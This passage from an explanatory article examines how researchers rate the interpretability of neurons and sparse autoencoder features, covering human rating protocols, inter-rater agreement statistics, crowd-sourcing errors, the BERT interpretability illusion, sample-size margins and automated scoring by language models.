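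Ratings also vary by layer. Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In GPT-2 Small, they judged 97 percent of the sampled features interpretable in three of the twelve layers, but only 60 percent in another. The average was 80 percent. They judged 66 percent interpretable in the one layer of Gemma-2B that they examined, but a single layer can't show whether the larger model's features are less interpretable overall.

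### Choosing what the raters see

Elhage and colleagues showed their raters about 20 snippets of text per neuron, each a few paragraphs long, in which the neuron fired heavily. Red shading marked the tokens where it fired, with darker red for stronger activations, so raters could skim for a common theme. The team knew that the snippets contained few weak activations and only by chance included text where the supposed concept was present but the neuron didn't fire.

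The second omission was more serious than the team had expected. In a note added after publication, they wrote that they had hoped a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations. They concluded that judging neurons by their top examples is probably not a good guide for experiments on model design, which is what they had used it for.

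SoLU could raise the ratings even if the model had as many mixed neurons as before. When a concept is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks its activations, but the normalisation step that follows can scale them up again for the rest of the model to use. The raters saw the activations from before that step. A concept could therefore still share a neuron with others but show up there only as faint activity, which a selection of the strongest examples would leave out. Elhage and colleagues found some evidence that SoLU hides concepts in this way.

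Bricken and colleagues designed their study to avoid this. They divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 intervals of equal width and sampled evenly from them. The rater scored each interval separately against an interpretation of the whole unit, so a weak interval counts as much as a strong one, however many tokens fall into each. This is a compromise between counting every firing equally, which would let the most common activation strengths dominate, and looking only at the strongest activations.

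What raters see and are asked to do has varied since. In the Gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked for an explanation that held "in particular for its highest activating examples". A few months later, raters in the JumpReLU study saw examples from the full range of activations. Kissane and colleagues gave their raters dashboards with the top examples, examples from randomly chosen ranges, and the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. Marks and colleagues also showed which predictions changed most when they switched the unit off. Information about effects on the output can help a rater find the right interpretation, but a low rating may then come from confusing effects rather than mixed inputs.

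None of these protocols systematically tests sensitivity. People can test it for a single feature if a program can find the feature's concept in text. Kissane and colleagues studied a feature that predicts "board" when a word that came before "board" earlier in the text appears again, such as "black" after an earlier "blackboard". They wrote a program to find this pattern, searched a million tokens for cases where the pattern appeared but the feature did not fire, and read all 68 that they found. In each case, "board" was clearly not the word to expect, often because a different repetition in the text pointed more strongly to another word. Rating studies rarely include this step because few features have a concept that a program can find so easily.

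### Blinding the raters

The raters in these studies were often authors who hoped their new method would do well. Elhage and colleagues therefore mixed neurons from the SoLU and ordinary models in random order and did not tell the raters which model each neuron came from. Bricken and colleagues used a single rater, an author who was also blinded. In the Gated SAE study, the raters did not know which type of SAE a feature came from, which layer, or which part of the layer. The exception was Gemma-7B's attention layers, whose features they rated separately because of a debugging problem. They therefore knew where those features came from, but not which type of SAE had produced them.

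Blinded raters are not told whether a unit is a neuron or an SAE feature, but they still see its examples. Someone who has spent months reading SAE features may well guess that a jumble of unrelated snippets belongs to a neuron. This matters less when comparing two kinds of SAE, because their features look alike.

Outside raters have no stake in the result, but they need to understand the task. Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers, although they recruited them from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They expect that a random sample of people would have given more varied ratings. Even these raters often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammar, such as a feature firing only on plural nouns. Marks and colleagues suggest trying different instructions. A rater who makes this mistake may give a clean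 grammatical feature a low rating because the topics of its examples vary.

### Setting the question and the scale

Elhage and colleagues gave their raters one to two minutes per neuron. A rater marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of its strongest firings. The category could be as narrow as the word "apple" or as broad as any phrase relating to music. They chose this low standard so that they could get through hundreds of neurons. By contrast, researchers had needed two papers to establish with confidence what a handful of curve-detecting neurons in a vision model do. The team expected errors in both directions, because a rater working this quickly could accept a wrong explanation or miss a simple one. The 80 percent rule also lets a neuron pass when up to a fifth of its strongest firings don't fit the explanation.

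Raters in the Gated SAE study decided whether a feature's behaviour had an explanation, wrote down any they found, and answered yes, maybe or no. Raters in the JumpReLU study had the same three options, but were asked whether the feature was "mostly monosemantic". A rater who explained a feature as "fires on Korean text and on academic citations" could answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Marks and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 100 for interpretability and a second scale for how complex the feature's meaning was. A finer scale records more of what the rater thinks, but the scores have no fixed meaning, so two raters with the same opinion of a feature might give it 60 and 75.

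The rubric that Bricken and colleagues used is the most detailed of these scales. The rater first forms an interpretation from the examples in all intervals and from the next tokens that the unit makes more likely. Five ratings follow, and their sum is the score. Suppose that a rater concludes that an invented feature responds to units of measurement in recipes, such as "g" in "200 g flour":

| What the rater judges | Range | Invented feature | Reason |
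|---|---|---|---|
| confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 2 | it might respond to measurements in general |
| how well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 | 4 | a few come from chemistry instructions |
| how well the more likely next tokens fit it | 0–3 | 2 | "flour" and "butter" fit, some word fragments do not |
| whether next tokens that do not fit have clearly smaller effects | 0–1 | 1 | the fragments gain much less than "flour" |
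| how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 | 3 | it names one kind of word in one kind of text |

The feature scores 12. The ranges add up to 15, but the highest possible score is 14, because the fourth rating applies only if the third is below its maximum. The fourth rating can restore a point lost to the small, apparently random effects on irrelevant tokens that most features have.

In the last row of the rubric, "specific" means narrow, not that the concept is usually present when the feature fires. A feature for commas can score higher there than a feature for punctuation, even if both are equally clean, so a larger dictionary with more finely split features has a small advantage. An interval can also have a high total despite a low second rating. Suppose that when the recipe feature fires weakly, nearly all the highlighted tokens are ordinary numbers in other kinds of text. The second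 rating drops from 4 to 1, but the other ratings mostly concern the feature as a whole. If they stay the same, the interval still scores 9. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, a threshold they described as very subjective. Anyone using the rubric to look for second meanings should therefore report the second rating separately.

### Counting the results

In models of four sizes, from 1 to 40 layers, the raters marked about 35 percent of ordinary neurons and about 60 percent of SoLU neurons as interpretable. Elhage and colleagues found a similar gap at each size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 16-layer model with only the normalisation step scored about halfway between the two, so SoLU does not explain the whole gap.

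The largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, had a much smaller gap, 33 percent against 42 percent. That is about 20 neurons against 25, a difference that often arises by chance in samples of 60. The team did not know why the benefit had shrunk, but thought that neurons in larger models might represent more sophisticated concepts, which people are less likely to recognise in two minutes. If so, the time limit lowered the score, and a study with fixed viewing times would underrate large models. Alternatively, SoLU may work less well in deep models.

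The percentages also depended on who was rating. One of the three annotators marked about 20 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons as interpretable, while the other two marked about 40 and 60 percent. The measured benefit of SoLU was therefore about 40 percentage points for one annotator and 20 for the others. When the annotators discussed the difference after unblinding, it seemed that the first had set a higher bar and was less willing to ignore small activations. This fits the larger gap, since SoLU shrinks small activations and would give such a rater less to object to. But the model may still use some of what SoLU shrinks in later layers, so the stricter annotator's gap is not necessarily more accurate.

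Bricken and colleagues found a median score of 0 out of 14 for neurons and 12 for feature intervals. A zero means the rater could not form a hypothesis. The gap is wide enough that a somewhat stricter or more lenient rater would probably have found it too, and two automated tests in the same paper supported it. The study is weaker evidence about individual features, because the rater saw only 412 intervals from 162 units, an average of two or three of each unit's 11 intervals. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones, so some features may have had further meanings at low activations.

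A high score also needs a baseline, because an SAE can find features that look interpretable even in a model that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights of their transformer and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and a rater could easily describe those. The team could make little sense of the other features. They did not score any of the shuffled model's features with the rubric, so there is no baseline for the score of 12.

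Differences between SAE designs are much smaller than the difference between features and neurons. In the Gated SAE study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had five people rate 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and seven people rate 192 from Gemma-7B. They scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 1 and "yes" as 2, then compared each person's ratings of a Gated feature and a standard feature from the same place in the same model. A strict rater lowers both scores in a pair, so strictness mostly cancels out. Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 and a p-value of 0.06. The team concluded only that Gated features were at least comparable to standard ones.

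When they broke the results down by the part of the layer that the SAE was trained on, the advantage was 0.40 points for SAEs trained on the output of the MLP layers, which contain the neurons, and close to zero for the other two kinds of output. The 0.40-point advantage has a p-value of 0.003, but comparing three kinds of output makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance, so a new study would have to confirm the result.

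The JumpReLU study spread its ratings more evenly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, covering three designs, three layers, three parts of each layer and three levels of sparsity. Each of five raters saw one feature from every SAE, in random order, which gave 405 ratings. The three designs received similar ratings. With 135 ratings per design, though, a difference of roughly 12 percentage points in the share of yes answers could be due to chance. These results therefore rule out a large difference between the designs, but not a moderate one. Five ratings per SAE are also too few to rank individual SAEs.

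Small samples also limit comparisons between layers. Kissane and colleagues report 77 percent for one layer and 80 percent for the next, a difference of one feature out of 30. They warn that the samples are small and that human judgement may be flawed.

Results from different studies cannot be put on a common scale. Ordinary neurons had a 35 percent chance of passing in one study, a median score of 0 out of 14 in another and a mean score of 32.6 out of 100 in a third. All three results suggest that most neurons are hard to interpret, but they do not show whether one model's neurons are easier to interpret than another's.

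### Comparing models across years

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine old and new image models on the same test to see whether models are becoming easier to understand. The oldest, GoogLeNet, was then almost a decade old and had 6.8 million parameters, while the largest model had 89 million. Some of the models were trained on one million images and others on 400 million.

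The researchers tested participants rather than asking for their opinions. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. They then saw two new images and had to pick the one that activates the unit more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50 percent. More than 1,900 people recruited online gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks. About 30 people saw each unit. The researchers chose each unit by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, because later layers have more units and would otherwise have dominated the sample.

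Participants were right about 80 percent of the time for all nine models. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the most recent designs did slightly worse. The models' accuracy at classifying images, which ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, did not predict how well participants did. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that scale alone does not make models easier to interpret and that developers would have to aim for interpretability explicitly.

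Because the test has right answers, scores from different models are easier to compare than opinions. But the test measures how predictable a unit is, which is not quite the same as monosemanticity. For example, GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If the nine example images include both, a participant choosing between a car and a brick wall will correctly pick the car. A polysemantic unit can therefore get a perfect score if the examples cover all its meanings.

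The same study also measured the problem with relying on top examples. In the main experiment, the two new images were the strongest and weakest in the whole dataset. For two of the models, the researchers repeated the experiment with the same example images but less extreme new ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Performance dropped sharply even at this first step, and units that had scored well in the easy version did not reliably score well in the harder ones. The researchers considered whether the task had become unfair because the weaker images might belong to a separate kind of behaviour, but the activations tapered off smoothly without a second peak. There could still be a second meaning, since two meanings can overlap in strength. In either case, people who had seen only the extremes understood much less of the unit's behaviour than their 80 percent score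 suggested.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) updates this kind of study with SAE features from six vision transformers. Two were trained on labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, trained on broad data for use in many tasks. In one test, participants predicted where in a new image a feature would fire, and in the other they described what it represents. The analysis covers 13,400 responses from 377 people. The foundation models were consistently less interpretable than models of the same size trained on labelled images, and again interpretability did not correlate with performance on other tasks. The two tests ranked the models similarly, which is some evidence that the result does not depend on the choice of test. The scores cannot extend the series from 2023 because both the units and the tasks are different. Measuring a trend would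 require repeating one protocol on each new generation of models.

The main obstacle is cost. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and about $25,000. At the same price per unit, a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost around $470,000, and reading text takes longer than comparing pictures. Many researchers therefore use language models to rate features and people to check the ratings. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce feature splitting and absorption, used a language model to rate the features and had three annotators repeat its task on 30 of them. Each annotator predicted 450 times whether a feature would fire, and the language model's predictions matched theirs 97.3 percent of the time.

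## How far human ratings depend on the rater

If one paper reports that 60 percent of its features are interpretable and another reports 70 percent, the second team may have a better method or may only have rated differently. Excluding some features is enough to produce the gap. Suppose raters judge 600 of the 1,000 features in a dictionary interpretable, which is 60 percent. If 143 of the other 400 fire too rarely for anyone to make sense of them, and the team excludes them before rating, the same 600 features make up 70 percent of the remaining 857.

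The pass threshold, the choice of examples, the time allowed and the breadth of an acceptable concept can change the figure just as easily. The rater's expertise can also change it, because an expert recognises more concepts than a beginner but may also apply a stricter standard. Comparing the two methods would require showing features from both to the same raters under the same conditions.

### Strictness and random disagreement

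Two raters can disagree because one has a higher standard, or because their judgements differ from feature to feature in no consistent direction. A simple statistical model separates the two by treating the rating that rater *j* gives feature *i* as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = \mu + q_i + s_j + e_{ij}$$

Here *μ* is the average rating, *q_i* is how far feature *i* lies above or below it, and *s_j* is how lenient rater *j* is compared with the others. The last term, *e_ij*, covers everything else, such as a lapse of attention or one person's odd reaction to one feature.

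If every rater rates features from both methods, as in the Gated SAE study, *s_j* is in both averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Blinding helps ensure this by keeping raters from being more lenient with the method they favour. *s_j* also cancels only if a rater's strictness affects both methods equally, and the stricter annotator's in the SoLU study did not.

A blinded comparison does not remove the random part, *e_ij*, which averages out only as the number of ratings grows. When the answer is pass or fail, random errors also shrink the measured gap between methods. Suppose 35 percent of the units from one method and 60 percent from another deserve to pass, and raters give the wrong answer 13 percent of the time. They will pass about 39 percent and 57 percent, so the measured gap will be about 18 points instead of the true 25.

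### Cohen's kappa and the intraclass correlation

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of features on which two raters give the same answer. But raters who pass nearly everything will agree on nearly everything, even if they never look at the features. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The observed agreement is *p_o*, and *p_e* is the agreement expected by chance if each rater passed as many features as they actually did but the two chose independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

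Suppose that two raters judge the same 100 features:

| | Second rater passes | Second rater fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater passes | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| First rater fails | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 features, so *p_o* is 0.70. By chance, both would pass 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 of the features and both would fail 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so *p_e* is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

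Part of this disagreement comes from the second rater being stricter. The first rater passes 20 more features, so the two must disagree on at least 20, and kappa could not have been higher than 0.60. The other ten disagreements, five in each direction, do not affect either pass rate. If the raters were comparing two methods, the 20-point difference between the raters could cancel out, but the other disagreements would remain as noise.

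For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the rated items. In the terms of the model above, where each σ² is the variance of one term, the version called ICC(2,1) is

$$\mathrm{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

ICC(2,1) measures the reliability of a single person's rating. ICC(2,k) measures the reliability of the average of *k* raters, and is higher because it divides the rater variance and the residual variance by *k*. A low ICC can mean that raters differ in strictness or rate inconsistently. It can also mean that the items are nearly equal in quality, because even small disagreements between careful raters are then large compared with the differences between items.

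### Two studies with very different agreement

Two recent interpretability papers report opposite extremes of agreement between raters. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about the parts of a network, such as which filters in an image classifier respond to dogs. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that explains SAE features by linking the text that activates a feature to the words the feature promotes. For example, one feature responds to tourism and makes the names of destinations such as Malibu more likely. Both teams asked people to rate their system's output.

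| | Answers about network parts | Explanations of SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | nine, from beginners to experts | two SAE researchers |
| Task | rate seven qualities, such as usefulness and trustworthiness | rate how plausible the explanation is |
| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5, with 4 or more counted as a pass |
| Agreement | 32% exact | 92.5% on pass or fail |
| Agreement within one point | 78% | 92.5% |
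| Corrected agreement | ICC(2,1) of 0.066 | kappa of 0.826 |

Exact agreement in the first study was no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was −0.022. Chouman and colleagues call the study's 78 percent strong practical agreement, but most of the ratings were high, with an average of about 4, which makes close ratings likely even by chance. If raters gave 30 percent threes, 40 percent fours and 30 percent fives without reading the answers, two of them would agree exactly 34 percent of the time and come within one point of each other 82 percent of the time.

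The paper attributes the low ICC to systematic differences in strictness, because experts' ratings averaged 3.76 and beginners' averaged 4.17. That difference is too small to explain much. With ratings spread as in the example, the differences between the expertise groups would account for about 5 percent of the variance, and removing them would raise the ICC from 0.066 to only about 0.07. Individual raters may have differed in strictness more than the groups did, but the paper also reports Kendall's W, which compares only the order of ratings, so strictness doesn't affect it. W runs from 0 to 1, and nine people ranking at random would average 0.11. For the evaluators' ordering of the seven qualities from highest to lowest rated, W was 0.26 for one version of the system and 0.08 for another. Random disagreement, or answers too similar in quality to tell apart, probably explains more of the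 low ICC than strictness does.

The second study's raters had a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.841 on the full five-point scale, so the scale is not the main reason the study did better. This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and for two raters it nearly equals ICC(2,1). The two specialists shared a background and judged whether the evidence supported a stated link, a fairly concrete question that depends less on the rater than usefulness or trustworthiness does.

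The choice of features also raised their kappa. Liu and colleagues drew their 40 features from those with low, middle and high automated scores, so the sample contained clear failures as well as clear successes. Their figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.57. If both raters had instead passed 95 percent of the features, chance agreement would have been about 0.905, and the same 92.5 percent agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.21. Kappa is therefore likely to be higher for a sample chosen for its variety than for features drawn at random.

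The same two people agreed less when the task changed. They judged whether a feature's triggers and effects express the same concept, two linked concepts or unrelated ones, and chose the same label for 70 percent of the features, with a kappa of 0.576. On the earlier task they disagreed on three of 40 features, and with so few cases the kappa of 0.826 has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. A rater can also find an explanation plausible without the feature being monosemantic, so a study of monosemanticity has to measure agreement on its own question.

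### Errors in crowd-sourced ratings

Specialists are scarce, so some researchers hire crowd workers, who do small online tasks for a few cents each. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, measured how often such workers make mistakes. They chose five image-classifier neurons with unambiguous concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine workers say whether the concept was present in each of 300 images. The workers' answers differed from the dataset's own labels about 13 percent of the time.

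This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard. A worker who is wrong 13 percent of the time will correctly mark about 9 of them but also wrongly mark about 129 of the other 990. Only 6 percent of the marked images then contain a lizard, so a neuron that detects lizards perfectly will appear to miss most of the lizards.

Cost is the other obstacle. Having three workers label every image in the test set would cost about $600 for one description of one neuron. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), this is one of the main reasons earlier crowd studies showed workers only the images that strongly activate a neuron. Those studies could measure specificity but not sensitivity.

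Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the cost in two ways. The first was importance sampling, which meant mostly showing workers images where the neuron fired strongly and where the concept was likely to be present according to SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text. They then reduced each image's weight in proportion to how over-represented it was, so that the selection would not bias the result. This needed about 30 times fewer labels than choosing images at random.

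The second change was to combine the workers' answers using Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. If 1 percent of images contain the concept and two workers both say that it is present, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} \approx 0.31$$

A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present. If SigLIP's estimate puts the chance at one half instead of 1 percent before anyone answers, two yeses raise it to 98 percent. Using these estimates cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. The team evaluated 1,000 pairs of neurons and descriptions, with two workers per image and 90 images per pair, for $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. They expected the resulting correlations to be off by 12 to 16 percent on average.

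The cheapest version combines the workers' ratings with SigLIP's output, so it is no longer a purely human judgement. The correction also assumes that errors are random, so it cannot help when every worker lacks the same knowledge. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over accurate ones that require expertise. Few of them would recognise base64, for example, so adding more workers would not help.

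### The BERT interpretability illusion

Raters can also agree with one another and all be wrong. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four datasets for the sentences that most strongly activate individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For neuron 221, the top sentences among questions posted on Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those in novels showed characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have found a clear and consistent meaning.

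The researchers then rated sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set came from a neuron, from a random direction in activation space or from a random draw of sentences. Two people judged each set:

| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a neuron's strongest activations | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| a random direction's strongest activations | 82% | 0% | 18% |
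| random sentences | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The raters agreed well about neurons, but the patterns they saw changed with the dataset. Across the four datasets, they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons did, so a high score for neurons in such a study does not show that neurons are more meaningful than random directions.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, the datasets occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset have little in common with those in another. Second, similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic. The third cause is the raters. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences,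 while another found 40 in 25 sets.

The obvious precaution is to use varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) examined neurons that promote one particular next token, using a corpus assembled from many smaller datasets. The paper checked that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of these datasets, which makes a consistent pattern more convincing. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its maximum only in one kind of text, since all the top examples might then be of that kind. To notice a second meaning, a rater would need to see examples from each dataset separately, including some that activate the neuron more weakly.

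### How many units a comparison needs

Even with perfect raters, a small sample may not represent the whole model. If a study rates *n* units from each of two groups and finds pass rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Elhage and colleagues rated 60 neurons per model. For pass rates of 35 and 60 percent, the expression under the root is (0.2275 + 0.24)/60 = 0.0078, which gives a margin of 17 percentage points. The true gap could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 42 points. For the largest model, the pass rates are 33 and 42 percent and the margin is also 17 points. That 9-point gap has a plausible range of −8 to 26, so there may be no real difference.

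It also can't rule out that SoLU helped the largest model as much as the smaller ones, because a gap of 25 points is still just inside the range. Pooling the four smaller sizes gives 240 neurons per group and a much more precise estimate of their gap. The largest model's gap is 16 points smaller, with a margin of error of about 19 points. The apparent loss of benefit in the largest model could therefore be chance, and there may be no real effect for theories to explain. A study would need about 450 neurons per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of 9 points.

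Small samples remain common. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a standard SAE with a new design that stores fewer learned values. Blinded language models judged 25 features from each design. The paper calls the larger of the new design's two versions "statistically indistinguishable" from the standard SAE. But with 25 features per group and pass rates near one half, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 28 percentage points, so a study of this size could miss a large difference.

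These margins account for the choice of units but not the choice of raters, and a study with three raters provides little evidence of how a fourth would have rated the same units. Having more people rate the same 60 neurons improves the ratings of those neurons but gives no information about the rest of the model.

### Why human judgement is still the standard

Human judgement is noisy, but researchers still use it to validate other scores. Liu and colleagues recruited their two specialists to check a score from a language model, and *C²R* used its three annotators for the same purpose. If an automated score disagreed with careful people about clear cases, there would be little reason to think it measured whether people can understand a feature.

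Human ratings can also rank methods within one study, where their lack of a common scale does not matter. In Marks and colleagues' study, random SAE features scored well above random neurons. Smaller differences need more caution. Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods of describing neurons in two image models, and the same method came first in both. When the study used SigLIP's estimates to help combine the ratings, that method had a clear lead on one model, but it also uses SigLIP to choose its descriptions, which may have given it an advantage. Without those estimates, it still came first on both models, but by little more than one standard error each time.

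Noise in the ratings also limits how strongly any other score can correlate with them. Under the model above, a score that tracked the true quality of each item perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at about the square root of ICC(2,1). Chouman and colleagues report an ICC(2,1) of 0.066, so the highest correlation to expect is about 0.26. The average of their nine raters had an ICC of 0.377, which raises the limit to about 0.61. An automated score that correlates with human ratings at 0.6 may therefore be mediocre or close to perfect, depending on how well the raters agree.

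## Scoring features with a language model

Language models can do both parts of a rater's job. One model, the explainer, reads passages on which a feature fires and writes a short description of what they share. Another, the judge, uses only this description to predict where the feature fires in text that the explainer has not seen. The automated score measures how well these predictions match the true activations.

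*C²R* prints an example of each step. The explainer received 15 passages in which tokens such as "round", "circular" and "cylindrical" were marked with their activation strengths, and had to summarise the pattern in at most 30 words. The judge then received a description, "words describing round or circular shapes", and 15 new passages in random order. It had to list the passages in which the feature should fire at least once. Six of the new passages contain "round" or "circular", but one of these is about the eleventh round of a racing series, so the judge has to decide whether the description covers that use.

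### From neurons to millions of features

The procedure comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score descriptions for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. OpenAI, where the team worked, reported that over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and people still wrote better ones than GPT-4 did. Later that year, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* found high error rates even among GPT-4's most confident descriptions.

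Bricken and colleagues used the same approach to compare SAE features with neurons. Anthropic's Claude explained each unit, then used the explanation to predict the unit's activations on 60 examples of nine tokens each, for 540 predictions in total. Half of the examples came from across the unit's activation range, and the team weighted the results to offset this selection. Claude predicted the activations of features significantly better than those of neurons.

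They also tested whether the descriptions fit the units' effects. Claude saw a description and a possible next token, and judged whether the unit makes that token more likely. Half of the tokens were those the unit promotes most and half were random, so guessing would give 50 percent. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons. It had written the descriptions from the text that activates each unit, without seeing the promoted tokens, so the result is evidence that the text that activates a feature tends to match the tokens it promotes.

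Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the procedure cheap enough for whole dictionaries. They gave the explainer 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long. Having a judge check 100 passages per feature cost an estimated $588 to $676 per 100,000 features with their newer scores, compared with at least $3,600 with the original score. At the $588 rate, scoring a dictionary of 131,072 features would cost about $770, compared with the earlier estimate of $470,000 for testing it with people.

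### What each score measures

Researchers use several scores, which differ mainly in what they ask the judge to do.

| Score | The judge's task | The number reported |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predict the activation on every token | correlation with the true activations |
| Detection | say whether a passage activates the feature | accuracy of the answers |
| Fuzzing | say whether the marked tokens fit the description | accuracy of the answers |
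| Purity | rate how clearly a passage expresses the concept | how far such passages dominate the feature's strongest activations |
| Rubric | rate how well the description fits an activating passage | average rating |

Simulation is the score that Bills and colleagues introduced. If *a_t* is the true activation on token *t* and *s_t* is the judge's prediction, the score is the Pearson correlation

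$$r = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

where bars denote averages. Suppose that a feature's activations on four tokens are 0, 6, 0 and 0. Predictions of 0, 10, 0 and 0 score 1, because correlation ignores the overall scale. Predictions of 0, 10, 10 and 0 score only 0.58. Bricken and colleagues used the Spearman correlation instead, which applies the same formula to the ranks of the values.

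Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort goes into the wrong problem. An SAE feature is zero on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activations lies in whether it fires, and a description should work as a yes-or-no test. Detection applies this idea to whole passages. The natural way to score it is balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's success on the two kinds of passage:

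$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{P} + \frac{TN}{N}\right)$$

Here *P* is the number of passages that activate the feature, and *TP* is how many of them the judge marks. *N* is the number that do not activate it, and *TN* is how many of those the judge leaves unmarked. If six of 15 passages activate a feature, a judge that never marks anything is right 60 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is ½(0 + 1) = 0.5, the same as random guessing. When a test has equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages, as in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

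Some papers report the area under the curve (AUC) instead. This is the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen non-activating one, with ties counting as half. If the judge can only answer yes or no, AUC and balanced accuracy are equal. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses AUC for both detection and fuzzing.

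Fuzzing applies the yes-or-no question to individual tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens marked and says whether every marked token fits the description. In some passages the marks are on tokens where the feature fires, and in others they are not. The score uses the same formula as detection, with correct and incorrect markings replacing activating and non-activating passages.

Purity comes from Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*. The judge rates passages as 0 if the described concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The researchers discard the 1s, sort the remaining passages by how strongly they activate the feature and compute the average precision:

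$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\, p_j$$

At each position *j* in the sorted list, the precision *p_j* is the share of passages so far that contain the concept, and *r_j* is the share of all concept passages found so far. Suppose there are five passages, and the first, second and fourth contain the concept. The precision at those positions is 1, 1 and 3/4, so purity is their average, 0.92. If the last three passages had contained the concept instead, purity would have been 0.48.

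Discarding the middle rating removes the least reliable judgements. Puri and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o on 93 percent of the passages that GPT-4o rated 0 and 79 percent of those it rated 2, but only 45 percent of those it rated 1.

A rubric score averages all the ratings, as (1/*n*) Σ *r_i* for *n* activating passages with ratings *r_i*. For example, Templeton and colleagues collected ratings from 0 to 3 from Claude 3 Opus. Averaging the ratings separately for weak and strong activations shows where a description stops fitting. Because the judge sees only passages that activate the feature, a rubric score measures specificity but not sensitivity.

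### How the choice of passages changes the test

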